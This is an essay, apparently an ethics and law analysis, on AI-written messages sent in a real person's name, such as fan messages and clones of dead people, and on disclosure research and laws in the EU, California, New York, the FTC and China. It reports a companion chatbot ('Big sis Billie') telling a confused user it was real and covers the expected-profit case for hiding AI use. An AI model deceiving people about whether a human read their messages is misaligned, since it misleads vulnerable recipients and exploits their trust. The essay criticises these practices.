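A singer licenses a clone, approves how it behaves and then dies, and her estate keeps it running. Fans who know she is dead can't believe she is reading their messages, so the clone doesn't deceive them about her attention. It could still deceive fans who don't know she has died, or those who receive a message that supposedly dates from her lifetime, such as "I recorded this for you in the spring".

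Her approval also counts for less after her death. While she was alive, she could see what the clone was doing and stop it, and under the common law an agent's authority normally ends when the person who granted it dies. If the clone endorses a politician she had never heard of, it misrepresents her views even to fans who know it is a clone. The estate might also exploit fans without deceiving them, for example by tripling the price in the week of her funeral. Those fans would be in a similar position to the hiker in the desert.

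Dennett's own case is similar. Before the essay in *The Atlantic*, Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel worked on DigiDan, a chatbot trained on Dennett's writings, and put the same ten philosophical questions to Dennett and the chatbot. According to the Philosophical Disquisitions essay, experts on Dennett's work did better than chance at telling the answers apart, but the chatbot sometimes fooled them. Dennett died in 2024. An answer labeled as DigiDan's deceives nobody about its source, but a former student would be deceived if they received the same words as a letter found among Dennett's papers.

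### Which versions of the argument survive

The argument does not hold for every personal message written with AI. It fails for the condolence note, the thank-you from an authorised delegate and the formula that everyone recognises. A narrower version holds for messages that give the recipient good reason to think that a particular person attended to him. The sender must intend him to think so and know that it is false. She must also know that the truth would matter to some recipients, and this recipient must not have agreed to the pretence.

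This version doesn't require the sender to gain anything. A politician's office that had AI answer bereaved constituents in this way purely out of kindness would still deceive them. If the sender does gain, the practice is arguably also exploitation. The case for calling it that is strongest when the recipient has paid, confided or acted because of the false belief, or depends on the sender in the way Goodin describes.

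Not every such message is a serious wrong. Suppose a casual subscriber receives a false "thinking of you", smiles and deletes it. Even if the agency has deceived him, he has given up nothing because of it. It is much more serious to use the name of someone a subscriber has trusted for years to get him to describe his child's death, even if he never pays anything.

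## What disclosure does and what it must say

The case against simulated personal attention depends on recipients not knowing the truth, so disclosure is an obvious remedy. But a notice about AI can be accurate and still leave recipients believing that a particular person has given them attention.

### Four facts a notice can convey

Suppose an AI answers fans in the name of a singer, Mara. Her agency could tell fans that the service uses AI somewhere, that AI wrote a particular message, that Mara didn't read what the fan wrote, or that Mara approved the system. A fan who learns only one of these facts can still be wrong about the others.

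| What the notice conveys | Sample wording | What the fan may still believe |
|---|---|---|
| The service uses AI | "We use AI to improve your experience." | AI filters out spam, and Mara writes to him |
| AI wrote this message | "Written with the help of AI." | Mara read his letter, decided what to say and had AI tidy it up |
| Mara did not read his message | "Mara doesn't read messages sent to this account." | Someone on her staff read it and answered |
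| Mara approved the system | "Approved by Mara." | Mara checked this reply before it went out |

"Written with the help of AI" would fairly describe a reply from a councillor who reads a resident's letter, tells a model what to say and checks the result. It is also literally true of replies that software sends to 100,000 fans while Mara is asleep. A fan can't tell from the label how his reply was written, and the more natural reading is also the more flattering one, that Mara read his message and decided what to say.

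Her approval matters to fans for a different reason, because it distinguishes an authorised clone from an impostor. But disclosing only her approval makes her sound more involved than she is. The disclosure must also say that she didn't read his message, because nothing else directly corrects his belief that she did. He also needs to know that AI wrote the reply, or he may think he has confided in her human assistant.

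A notice could cover all this in three sentences: "An AI writes these messages. Mara hasn't read yours and won't see this reply. She has approved how the AI talks." The agency might prefer "Mara reads as many messages as she can", which could also be true. But if she reads 20 of the 100,000 messages that arrive each week, a fan who writes once has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being read, and most fans would guess a much higher chance.

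When and where a disclosure appears also matter. A fan who learns that he has been talking to an AI only after describing his father's death has lost the chance to decide whether to tell a machine. The notice above Bue Wongbandue's chat with "Big sis Billie" was accurate, but it soon scrolled out of sight.

### A doctor's name on an AI's reply

Research on medical messages is especially relevant because patients already trust their doctors. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a late 2023 survey of 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Each member received up to three imaginary exchanges in which a patient wrote to "Dr. T" about a missing prescription, nausea from an antibiotic, or a growth on a lung scan.

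Doctors wrote some of the replies, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the others. The researchers randomly presented the replies with a notice that Dr. T had written them alone, a notice that software had helped, or no notice, regardless of who wrote them. Participants rated the exchange on a five-point scale.

| Notice | Share satisfied | Satisfaction, compared with no notice | Feeling cared for, compared with no notice |
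|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | – | – |
| Dr. T wrote it without software | 82.0% | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Software helped and Dr. T checked it | 78.0% | −0.09 | −0.16 |

The AI notice lowered both ratings slightly, and feeling cared for fell more than satisfaction. The differences between no notice and the human notice could easily be due to chance. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients assume a human author unless told otherwise, though they didn't ask patients about this.

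Participants rated the AI's replies 0.43 points higher for feeling cared for, whichever notice they saw. That is nearly three times as much as the AI notice lowered the rating, so on these figures a reply labelled as AI would still score higher than an unlabelled one from a doctor. The doctors' replies were weak competition, though. Their answer about the missing prescription was "Sure, will send it over now", while GPT-3.5 wrote a paragraph that included an apology and thanked the patient for being diligent.

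However, the AI notice also assured patients that Dr. T had checked the message for accuracy before sending it. The small penalty is therefore for disclosing that AI helped write the message, and the experiment can't show how patients would react if they learned that Dr. T had never seen their question. That assurance may usually be true in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that, in trials with real patients, clinicians nearly always needed to edit the AI's drafts.

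Afterwards, 893 participants ranked five possible notices by how comfortable each made them with Dr. T's use of automated tools. The favourite, which a third ranked first, described the message as "written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". The only version containing the words "artificial intelligence" was ranked first by 9% and last by 35%, according to the supplement by Cavalier and colleagues. Duke's health system was adopting the favourite wording when the paper came out.

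The favourite wording is accurate if the doctor writes the reply and software polishes it, but "written by Dr. T." is misleading if software writes the whole reply and the doctor changes a word or two, as happened with the AI replies in this study. Asking patients which notice makes them most comfortable is likely to favour wording that plays down the AI. It would be better to ask them, after they read each notice, who chose the words and who read their question.

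### What senders lose by admitting it

Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, came closer to testing a message the sender had left entirely to AI. Their 547 participants each read a work email or a social media post supporting remote work, from someone called JT. They then learned that JT had written it alone, had used AI to refine it, or had left it to AI "without any assistance or oversight". The table shows how trustworthy they found JT on a scale from 1 to 7.

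| Who wrote the message | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT, with help from AI | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

In the work email, getting help from AI didn't significantly change trust in JT. Leaving the email to AI lowered trust by 1.42 points (Cohen's *d* of about 1.1), more than twice the largest label effect in the earlier experiments on closeness and empathy. In the social media post, even getting help reduced it. Sahebi and colleagues think people expect more personal warmth on social media and treat AI at work as a tool. A creator's messages to fans are surely more like the post.

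JT contributed to the text and oversaw it in the assisted version, but did neither in the version written by AI alone. The experiment therefore can't separate the negative effect of disclosing that AI wrote the words from the negative effect of disclosing that the sender wasn't involved. The experiment also used an opinion about remote work, which implies no attention to the reader.

Participants rated the importance of disclosing AI use at 5.40 out of 7. Their average answer when asked how a disclosure would affect their view of a text was 4.17, where 4 meant no effect. Sahebi and colleagues call the contrast between these answers and the low ratings of JT a "disclosure paradox", in which people want others to disclose AI use but don't expect that they will rate them lower for doing so.

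The paradox is narrower than it sounds. The general question was about someone who used AI "to help them to write a text", and trust in JT didn't fall significantly when AI helped with the work email. Participants did misjudge how they would react to AI help with a social media post, but nobody asked them to predict their reaction to a text written by AI alone.

The researchers, not JT, told participants about the AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether admitting AI use helps the sender. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, the management researchers Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann studied senders who disclosed AI use themselves. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, a University of Arizona news article, reports that trust fell every time. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted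 graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when senders added that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it. It fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

Disclosure may reduce trust because people take it as evidence of how much the sender cared. In a follow-up by the same two researchers, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, people who learned of AI use thought the work was done in a less typical way and the sender was less committed and less authentic. Better wording probably can't remove that inference. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 people, in which the penalty persisted despite several attempts to reduce it. The penalty also applied to writing done with AI's help.

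### A label does little to weaken an argument

A notice that lowers trust in the sender won't necessarily make the message less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

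The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, yet their opinions moved about as far as those of people who saw no label, with a difference of 0.11 points. Given the margin of error, the label is unlikely to have reduced the effect by more than about 1.7 points, which is less than a fifth of the total. Older participants were an exception, as messages with the AI label moved them less than messages with the human label.

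These results come from 2024. The label described the AI as an expert, which may have offset any distrust. The arguments were also factual, and Gallegos and colleagues expect that labels might matter more for messages in a personal, human-sounding style.

Other research has found that labels can affect what people believe. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 554 people discussed Covid-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief fell further if they thought they were talking to a human. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-made images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. But an image can serve as proof that something happened, and an AI label undermines that proof in a way that it doesn't undermine an argument for paying athletes.

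Personalisation might weaken the effect of a label. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites experiments in which disclosure barely reduced the persuasiveness of AI messages tailored to the reader's personality. If that also holds for messages about a fan's own life, a labelled clone of Mara could still sell him a lot. He would know more about who was selling to him, but the label shouldn't count as protection against high-pressure sales.

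### Koko and the notice that may have worked

People often cite a test by Koko, a mental health service on which users support one another, as proof that disclosure ruins AI-written comfort. In October 2022, Koko let users who were helping others generate a reply with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and then edit, send or reject it. At the time, the service promised to connect people with "real people who truly get you". The company ended the test after a few days.

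Koko's co-founder Rob Morris described the test on Twitter in January 2023. About 4,000 people had received support, and AI had helped with some 30,000 messages. In tweets quoted by Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), Morris reported that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages higher than purely human ones. But once people learned that a machine had co-written them, he wrote, "it didn't work", because "Simulated empathy feels weird, empty."

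Readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived vulnerable people and then told them. Researchers criticised the company for running the test without an ethics review. Morris replied that Koko had not deceived anyone, since every message had carried the words "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, Morris explained that the "people" who had found the messages empty were Morris and the Koko team.

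If that is right, recipients preferred AI-assisted messages even though the messages carried a notice, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson usually drawn from the episode. Duke's patients similarly preferred the AI's replies by more than the notice lowered their opinion of them. But Koko published no data, Morris is the only source for the ratings, and nobody knows how many recipients read the notice.

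Recipients also could not tell from the notice how much thought a fellow sufferer had given to their problem, which was what mattered most. Morris told Vice that, over time, it became possible to spot messages that the helper had hardly edited. The same notice, "Written in collaboration with Koko Bot", appeared on those messages and on ones that a helper had carefully rewritten.

### When silence pays

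Schilke and Reimann found that senders can lose trust either by admitting to using AI or by being exposed. In an essay published by the University of Arizona, they describe the choice between disclosing and staying silent as difficult. Which is better commercially depends on how likely exposure is.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency earns $100,000 a year from AI messages that fans think a creator writes. If it clearly told fans that AI writes the messages, it would earn $80,000. If it says nothing and somebody exposes it, it loses $50,000 as fans leave, and a regulator might also fine it $200,000.

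| Chance of exposure in a year | Expected income if silent, with no fine | Expected income if silent, with a $200,000 fine | Income if open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $99,500 | $97,500 | $80,000 |
| 5% | $97,500 | $87,500 | $80,000 |
| 20% | $90,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| 50% | $75,000 | −$25,000 | $80,000 |

Disclosure pays when the chance of exposure, multiplied by the agency's total loss if exposed, is greater than the cost of disclosing. Without a fine, the chance has to exceed 40% ($20,000 / $50,000). The fine raises the potential loss to $250,000, which lowers the threshold to 8% ($20,000 / $250,000).

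A smaller disclosure penalty would also help. If the notice cost the agency only $3,000, disclosure would be more profitable than concealment whenever the chance of exposure was above 6%, even without a fine. Schilke and Reimann recommend that workplaces treat AI use as normal and legitimate, which might reduce the penalty for disclosing it in a cover letter. This approach seems less likely to work with Mara's fans, who might accept AI as normal and still not want to pay for a letter she never read. When fans object more strongly to the practice, the agency loses more money by disclosing it and has a stronger incentive to hide it.

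Nobody has measured how often agencies get caught. A single recipient is unlikely to notice, since Zhu and Molnar found that people rarely suspected AI in everyday messages on their own. But the more fans an agency has, the more likely it is that one of them will expose it. If each of 10,000 fans independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of discovering the AI and publishing proof, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one doing so within a year. Former employees and lawsuits add to the risk.

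Real proof is hard to get, however, as the developer who got a flirtatious account to say "Pineapple" found. Exposure may also hurt the wrong party, because an agency can move on to another creator while the exposed creator is left with a damaged reputation. She therefore has more reason than her agency to insist on a notice, provided she knows how the agency answers her fans.

In theory, honest sellers could solve the problem without fines. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if buyers assume the worst about a seller who stays silent, sellers with good news will reveal it. Sellers with slightly less good news will then disclose theirs too, to avoid being mistaken for the worst, until hardly any seller gains by staying silent. Creators who write their own messages would say so, and fans would conclude that the others use AI.

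Voluntary disclosure works only if buyers are suspicious of silence and sellers can prove what they say. But fans mostly seem to take silence as a sign of a human author, and any agency can have its software write "I answer all of these myself". Voluntary disclosure is therefore likely to fail where fans most need it. Sahebi and colleagues expect this kind of free-riding, in which people want others to disclose their use of AI but keep quiet about their own.

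### Labels that nobody takes in

Critics of mandatory labels worry that people will stop noticing them, as they have with cookie banners. Sahebi and colleagues' results suggest that many people don't take in even a new, prominent label. Right after learning who had written JT's message, participants had to identify the author. When JT had written it alone, 4.1% got it wrong, compared with 18.4% when AI had helped and 22.3% when AI had written everything. Most of those who got it wrong in the AI groups said a human had written it. They made up roughly one in six participants in both groups.

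Sahebi and colleagues suspect that people somewhat resist the idea that AI wrote a coherent text, though they can't rule out inattention. Festor and colleagues had a similar problem even after reminding their participants three times. A fan reading a singer's message on his phone late at night probably pays less attention to a disclosure than a paid survey participant does.

More detailed disclosure doesn't obviously help. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research in which detailed notices about AI in news articles led readers to check sources more but reduced their trust and willingness to subscribe, even though readers said they preferred the detail. But *The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 760 people in which ambiguous AI labels made people avoid content more than clear labels or no labels did.

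Labels also lose their value if they appear on everything. A rule that covered every use of AI would put the same label on the councillor's letter, an email with corrected spelling and a message Mara never saw, so fans couldn't tell from it whether anyone had read their letters. The notice "Mara hasn't read your message" would still be informative however common AI became. The objection is therefore strong against labels for any AI use, but much weaker against a notice that the apparent sender wasn't involved.

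### Reminding lonely people

Some laws now require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that these reminders may be useless or even harmful (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, 2026).

They point out that people who love a companion chatbot generally know what it is and become attached anyway. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) likewise found that users attached emotional significance to conversations they knew were artificial. Some people confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder that it isn't a person could strengthen the attachment it was meant to weaken. It could also be painful for an isolated user to be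 reminded that his only source of support isn't a person. The two researchers fear that in extreme cases, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

This opinion paper calls for research on when reminders help and when to pause them. The existing evidence is indirect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with other people, so reminders might matter if they change how human a chatbot seems, though the trial didn't test them.

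The objection applies to people who already know they are talking to an AI. A fan who thinks Mara is writing to him doesn't know that, so the first notice tells him something new, while a fortieth would mostly repeat it. The news may hurt him too, especially if he has been writing to her for years. That is a reason to tell him before the first message, when it would hurt him least.

For some people, though, a single notice is not enough. Bue asked Billie repeatedly whether it was real, and a person with memory problems may forget a notice by the next day. Repeated notices might protect a confused user even though they would distress a lonely but clear-headed one, and an operator often can't tell which of them is writing. A short line that stays visible at the top of the chat might suit both better than a recurring message that interrupts the conversation, but nobody seems to have compared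 the two.

### What a missing label comes to mean

Labels also affect how people judge unlabelled messages. When only some posts carry a warning, people find the others more credible, an "implied truth effect" that persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports this finding from earlier work. *Unspectacular Feed* cites a similar result, in which labelling AI images reduced belief in the false claims they illustrated but increased belief in false claims illustrated with human-made images.

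For personal messages, part of this effect would be rational. Imagine 1,000 messages in the names of various singers, of which AI wrote 600 and the singers wrote 400. Without labels, a well-informed fan should think there is a 40% chance that the singer wrote his message. If honest operators label 480 of the AI messages, the singers wrote 400 of the 520 left unlabelled, so the chance for an unlabelled message rises to 77%.

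| | No labels | Four in five AI messages labelled |
|---|---|---|
| AI messages without a label | 600 | 120 |
| Chance that an unlabelled message is from the singer | 40% | 77% |

Labelling has cut the number of potentially deceptive messages by 80%, to 120, but each remaining message is more convincing. These would come disproportionately from impostors and from agencies willing to break the rules, the senders most likely to abuse a fan's trust. With these invented numbers, labelling still seems clearly worthwhile unless each remaining message does several times as much harm as before.

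If fans already assume that a person wrote every message, as most people seem to, labels can't make unlabelled messages much more convincing. They may even make fans warier by reminding them that AI writes such messages. In an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, described in the same review of labelling research, people distrusted Airbnb hosts' profiles labelled as AI-written only if they thought they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles.

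Mara could reduce the remaining risk by stating on her verified page whether AI answers her messages and which accounts are hers. A fan who received an unlabelled message could then check it against a page that an impostor can't edit.

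## What the law requires

Mara's agency has a commercial reason to talk her out of publishing such a statement, but the law may require some disclosure anyway. Suppose she sells subscriptions that include private messages. With her approval, her agency has bought software from another company and connected it to her inbox, where it answers subscribers in her name. Nobody has told the subscribers. The rules in force in December 2026 vary with where a subscriber lives, and they often place the duty to disclose on someone other than Mara.

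### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. The article, titled *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The requirement doesn't apply if this is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

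A provider is a business that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The software company is the provider here. Mara's agency is a deployer, a business that uses the system under its own authority, and this part of Article 50 places no duty on deployers. The agency would become a provider if it built the software itself, or if it retrained the company's model and used the result under its own name.

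The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), approved in July, explain how the Commission interprets the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the Commission's interpretation, the software company can't let the agency decide whether to give the notice, because people have to receive it no matter who is using the system.

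Under the guidelines, the exception for obvious cases applies only when there is "almost no doubt left" that a person is dealing with an AI. Knowing that chatbots exist isn't enough, and a human profile picture or highly personalised replies make the AI less obvious. Mara's subscribers see her photograph and receive questions about their own lives, so the exception would not apply.

According to the guidelines, a single prominent notice before the first message will usually be enough, but a line in the terms and conditions or a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI" will not. The system must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks what it is or seems confused about it. If "Big sis Billie" told a confused man in the EU today that it was real, its provider would be in breach. The Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where people may form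 emotional attachments, as Mara's subscribers could well do.

Under the guidelines, AI agents, including those that manage someone's correspondence, should disclose whom they act for as well as that they are AI. If Mara's software counts as an agent, it would have to present itself as something like "an AI acting for Mara", but a subscriber still couldn't tell from that whether she had read his message.

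#### When a person presses send

An agency could avoid the notice by having chatters send the AI's drafts. The guidelines exempt AI-written replies that humans have "properly reviewed and sent", provided those humans are the main people the recipient is dealing with. Having the chance to review a draft is not enough, so a chatter who approves drafts without reading them probably wouldn't qualify. The exemption probably does cover a chatter who reads each draft and sends it as Mara, because it doesn't require the reviewer to be the person named on the message.

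#### Voice messages and video

Different rules apply if the software sends a voice message or a video. Article 50 requires deployers to label deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, things or events and would falsely seem authentic. The agency must label them, and so must Mara if she decides how the software is used. She can't claim the exemption for personal use, because the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* treats an activity as professional if it regularly earns someone money.

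Mara's approval doesn't affect whether the recording is a deepfake. The Commission's examples of deepfakes include a video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates employees on their work, and companies rarely make such videos without the chief executive's agreement.

The deepfake rule does not cover written messages. Deployers have to label AI-written text only if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, and a private message to a subscriber is neither published nor of public interest. So if Mara's agency has the software type "I've been thinking about you", Article 50 does not require the agency to label the message, but the agency must label the same words if the software speaks them in her cloned voice.

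#### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment extended deadlines for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but the duty to tell people they are talking to AI took effect on schedule. The only delay within Article 50 gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, which are hidden signals that let software recognise AI-made content. Mara's subscribers can't see these marks, and the Commission does not accept them as a substitute for telling people.

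The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice in June. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that on 8 July the Commission judged the code adequate for machine-readable marks and for labels on deepfakes and published text. The code does not cover the notice that Mara's subscribers would need, so the software company has to work out for itself how to comply with that duty, with help from the guidelines.

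National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies. A software company with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000, which might be less than it earns by hiding its use of AI.

#### Consumer law fills part of the gap

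Older European consumer law applies directly to the agency and Mara. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from misleading customers about a product's main characteristics, by what they say or leave out. If a subscriber is paying for messages from Mara, the fact that she neither reads nor writes them is surely one of those characteristics. The Commission adds that traders may have to disclose that a service runs on AI before the customer is bound by contract, even if the AI would be obvious once he started using the service.

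### California's chatbot laws

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, in effect since 2019, prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in the state "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity". The law applies only if the person using the bot also intends to deceive the recipient about the content of the communication, in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

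This seems to describe Mara's agency, but the agency would have two decent defences. The California Legislature's *Bots* (2025) repeats the existing definition of a bot as an automated account on which a person does none, or substantially none, of the posting and other activity. If Mara films and uploads her own videos, her account may not be a bot even if software writes every private message.

The agency could also argue that it misled the subscriber only about who wrote the message, while the law requires deception about its content. That defence would be weak for a message such as "I read your letter twice", whose content is false, and stronger for "Would you like to see my new video?". A bill to widen the law stalled in committee in August 2025.

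#### SB 243

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, applies more directly to simulated personal attention. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. If the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, the operator must clearly notify users that it is "artificially generated and not human". Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

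Mara's software seems to meet this definition. The agency could cite the law's exemption for bots used only for customer service or a business's operational purposes, but the software also asks about a subscriber's day, flirts with him and remembers his dog.

The law is less clear about who has to give the notice. SB 243 defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California, a definition written for apps where people sign up to talk to a chatbot. Mara's agency could claim that the subscription site runs the platform. The site could answer that it offers messaging between people and never provided a chatbot, particularly if its terms forbid chatbots, as OnlyFans's did in 2024. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects that it will remain uncertain which products the law covers.

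If 10,000 Californian subscribers each proved one violation and an injury, such as money they would not otherwise have spent, the operator would owe at least $10 million. That threat might worry a small company far more than a European fine of €60,000, but only if subscribers discovered the violations.

In September 2026, California added a third law, described in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), that prohibits a business from representing that a customer service chatbot is human. It applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so Mara's agency would be far too small to be covered. Customers can't sue under the law.

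### New York's companion law

New York's law on AI companions has been in force since November 2025. It covers AI systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal life. Software does all three if it recalls a subscriber's driving test, asks whether he was nervous, and returns to the subject the next day.

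The operator must tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction, though it need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Unlike California's, this duty applies whether or not a reasonable person would be misled. The law defines an operator as anyone who operates or provides the companion, which fits Mara's agency much more easily than California's definition does. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

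The law's drafters evidently had companion apps in mind, and the agency could argue that a man who thinks he is writing to Mara isn't "using" an AI companion. Accepting this argument would let an operator escape the law by hiding the AI well enough, so a court would have good reason to reject it.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, fits Mara's case poorly. It prohibits falsely posing as a business or government body, or falsely claiming to be affiliated with one. Mara's agency is affiliated with her and has her permission to use her name. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals. This would help a creator whose fans receive messages from an impostor, but it would probably not help fans who receive messages the creator authorised.

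The FTC's general power over deceptive practices is more promising. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive acts in commerce. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances and if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

Mara's messages could meet all three conditions. They suggest that she read what the subscriber wrote, and a reasonable person who pays for access to her inbox may well believe it. The false belief is material if subscribers would have spent less had they known the truth, which refund requests or a survey could help show. The conditions are the same whether a person or a machine wrote the messages, so the FTC could bring the same case against an agency that uses chatters.

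The FTC has acted against businesses that faked personal messages. In 2024 NGL Labs, which ran an anonymous messaging app, agreed to pay $5 million to settle charges from the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney. They alleged, among other things, that the company sent users computer-written messages that seemed to come from people they knew, then sold them a subscription by promising to reveal the senders. The supposed senders were unnamed, and no real person had approved the messages. An agency could try to distinguish Mara's case by pointing to her consent, but the subscriber's mistake about who wrote to him would be much the same.

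Section 5 is the federal law that best describes what is wrong with the practice, but subscribers can't sue under it, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation. More often, the FTC obtains an order to stop and can seek penalties if the company disobeys. The law therefore puts little immediate financial pressure on a small agency.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China introduced rules specifically for AI that imitates human interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* reports that five government agencies issued the interim measures on 10 April 2026 and that they took effect on 15 July. Singer and Sheehan (2026) explain that the draft, released in late December 2025, targeted addiction and other psychological harms from companions and chatbots. The draft would have required providers to tell users prominently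 that they were dealing with AI, and to remind users who showed signs of dependence.

Rules with this aim fit an app that sells an artificial girlfriend well, but fit Mara's inbox less well. The inbox's users signed up to hear from a real singer, and a regulator would first have to decide that the software behind it was a human-like interaction service.

China's 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated media, address Mara's case more directly. Service providers must conspicuously label AI dialogue that simulates a natural person if it might confuse or mislead the public. Services that edit faces or voices must also prompt users to notify the person depicted and get that person's separate consent. Mara has consented, so only the labelling rule would protect her subscribers.

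### The subscribers who sued over human chatters

*N.Z. v. Fenix*, a Californian lawsuit about human chatters, is a more useful guide than any court ruling on a case exactly like Mara's. ClassAction.org's *OnlyFans Lawsuit Alleges Subscribers Unknowingly Talk with Paid ‘Chatters’* summarises the 127-page complaint, filed in July 2024 against several agencies and Fenix International, the British company that owns OnlyFans. The plaintiffs alleged that OnlyFans sold authentic relationships with creators while agencies had chatters pose as them, and that the chatters kept up the pretence even when fans questioned it. The complaint accused OnlyFans of knowing about the practice, failing to enforce its own rules, and profiting through the 20% it takes from creators' earnings.

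The court dismissed the case on 12 December 2025 but allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint. According to Goldman's *OnlyFans Defeats “Chatter Scam” Claim*, the court's reasons mostly concerned OnlyFans' own responsibility for what happened on its site.

#### Platform immunity

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, generally protects websites from liability as the publisher of what other people post. The court held that Section 230 barred the claims to the extent that they were based on OnlyFans "facilitating communication" between subscribers and agencies. It did not bar claims based on OnlyFans' own promises of authentic relationships, because a company is responsible for what it promises its customers.

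Mara and her agency could not use Section 230 to defend messages they had sent themselves. A site that supplied the AI would also be in a weaker position than OnlyFans was, because its own software would have helped write the messages. But courts have not yet settled how Section 230 applies to AI-generated text.

#### Terms of service

The claims about OnlyFans' promises failed for other reasons. The terms of service contained an integration clause, which makes the written terms the whole agreement, so the plaintiffs couldn't rely on promises made elsewhere, such as in marketing. The terms also stated that purchases were contracts between fans and creators, for which OnlyFans was not responsible. The fraud claim failed because OnlyFans had disclosed that third parties might be involved and that it couldn't control how they used fans' content.

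This reasoning disadvantages subscribers, few of whom will have read the terms. The European Commission takes nearly the opposite approach to AI notices and does not count disclosures that appear only in terms and conditions. But the terms that protected OnlyFans could hurt Mara, because if the subscriber's contract is with her, she has to explain what she sold him.

The court also rejected two privacy claims. The plaintiffs said that OnlyFans had revealed what they watched, in violation of a federal law on video rentals, but the court found that an ordinary person couldn't identify a subscriber from his username. The wiretapping claim against the chatters failed because they allegedly read messages that had already arrived, and wiretapping requires intercepting messages on the way. A wiretapping claim might have more success against AI software that receives each message as it is being sent,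 depending on how the software is connected.

None of these rulings decides whether a creator or her agency has deceived a subscriber who pays to talk to her and unknowingly talks to someone else, or how much of his money he should get back. Goldman expects many more lawsuits over undisclosed AI from people who thought they were talking to humans.

A lawyer drafting the plaintiffs' briefs used ChatGPT without telling colleagues, and the briefs cited authorities that did not exist. The court fined the main law firm $10,000 and the lawyer $3,000, and refused to let them file corrected versions.

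#### Jurisdiction

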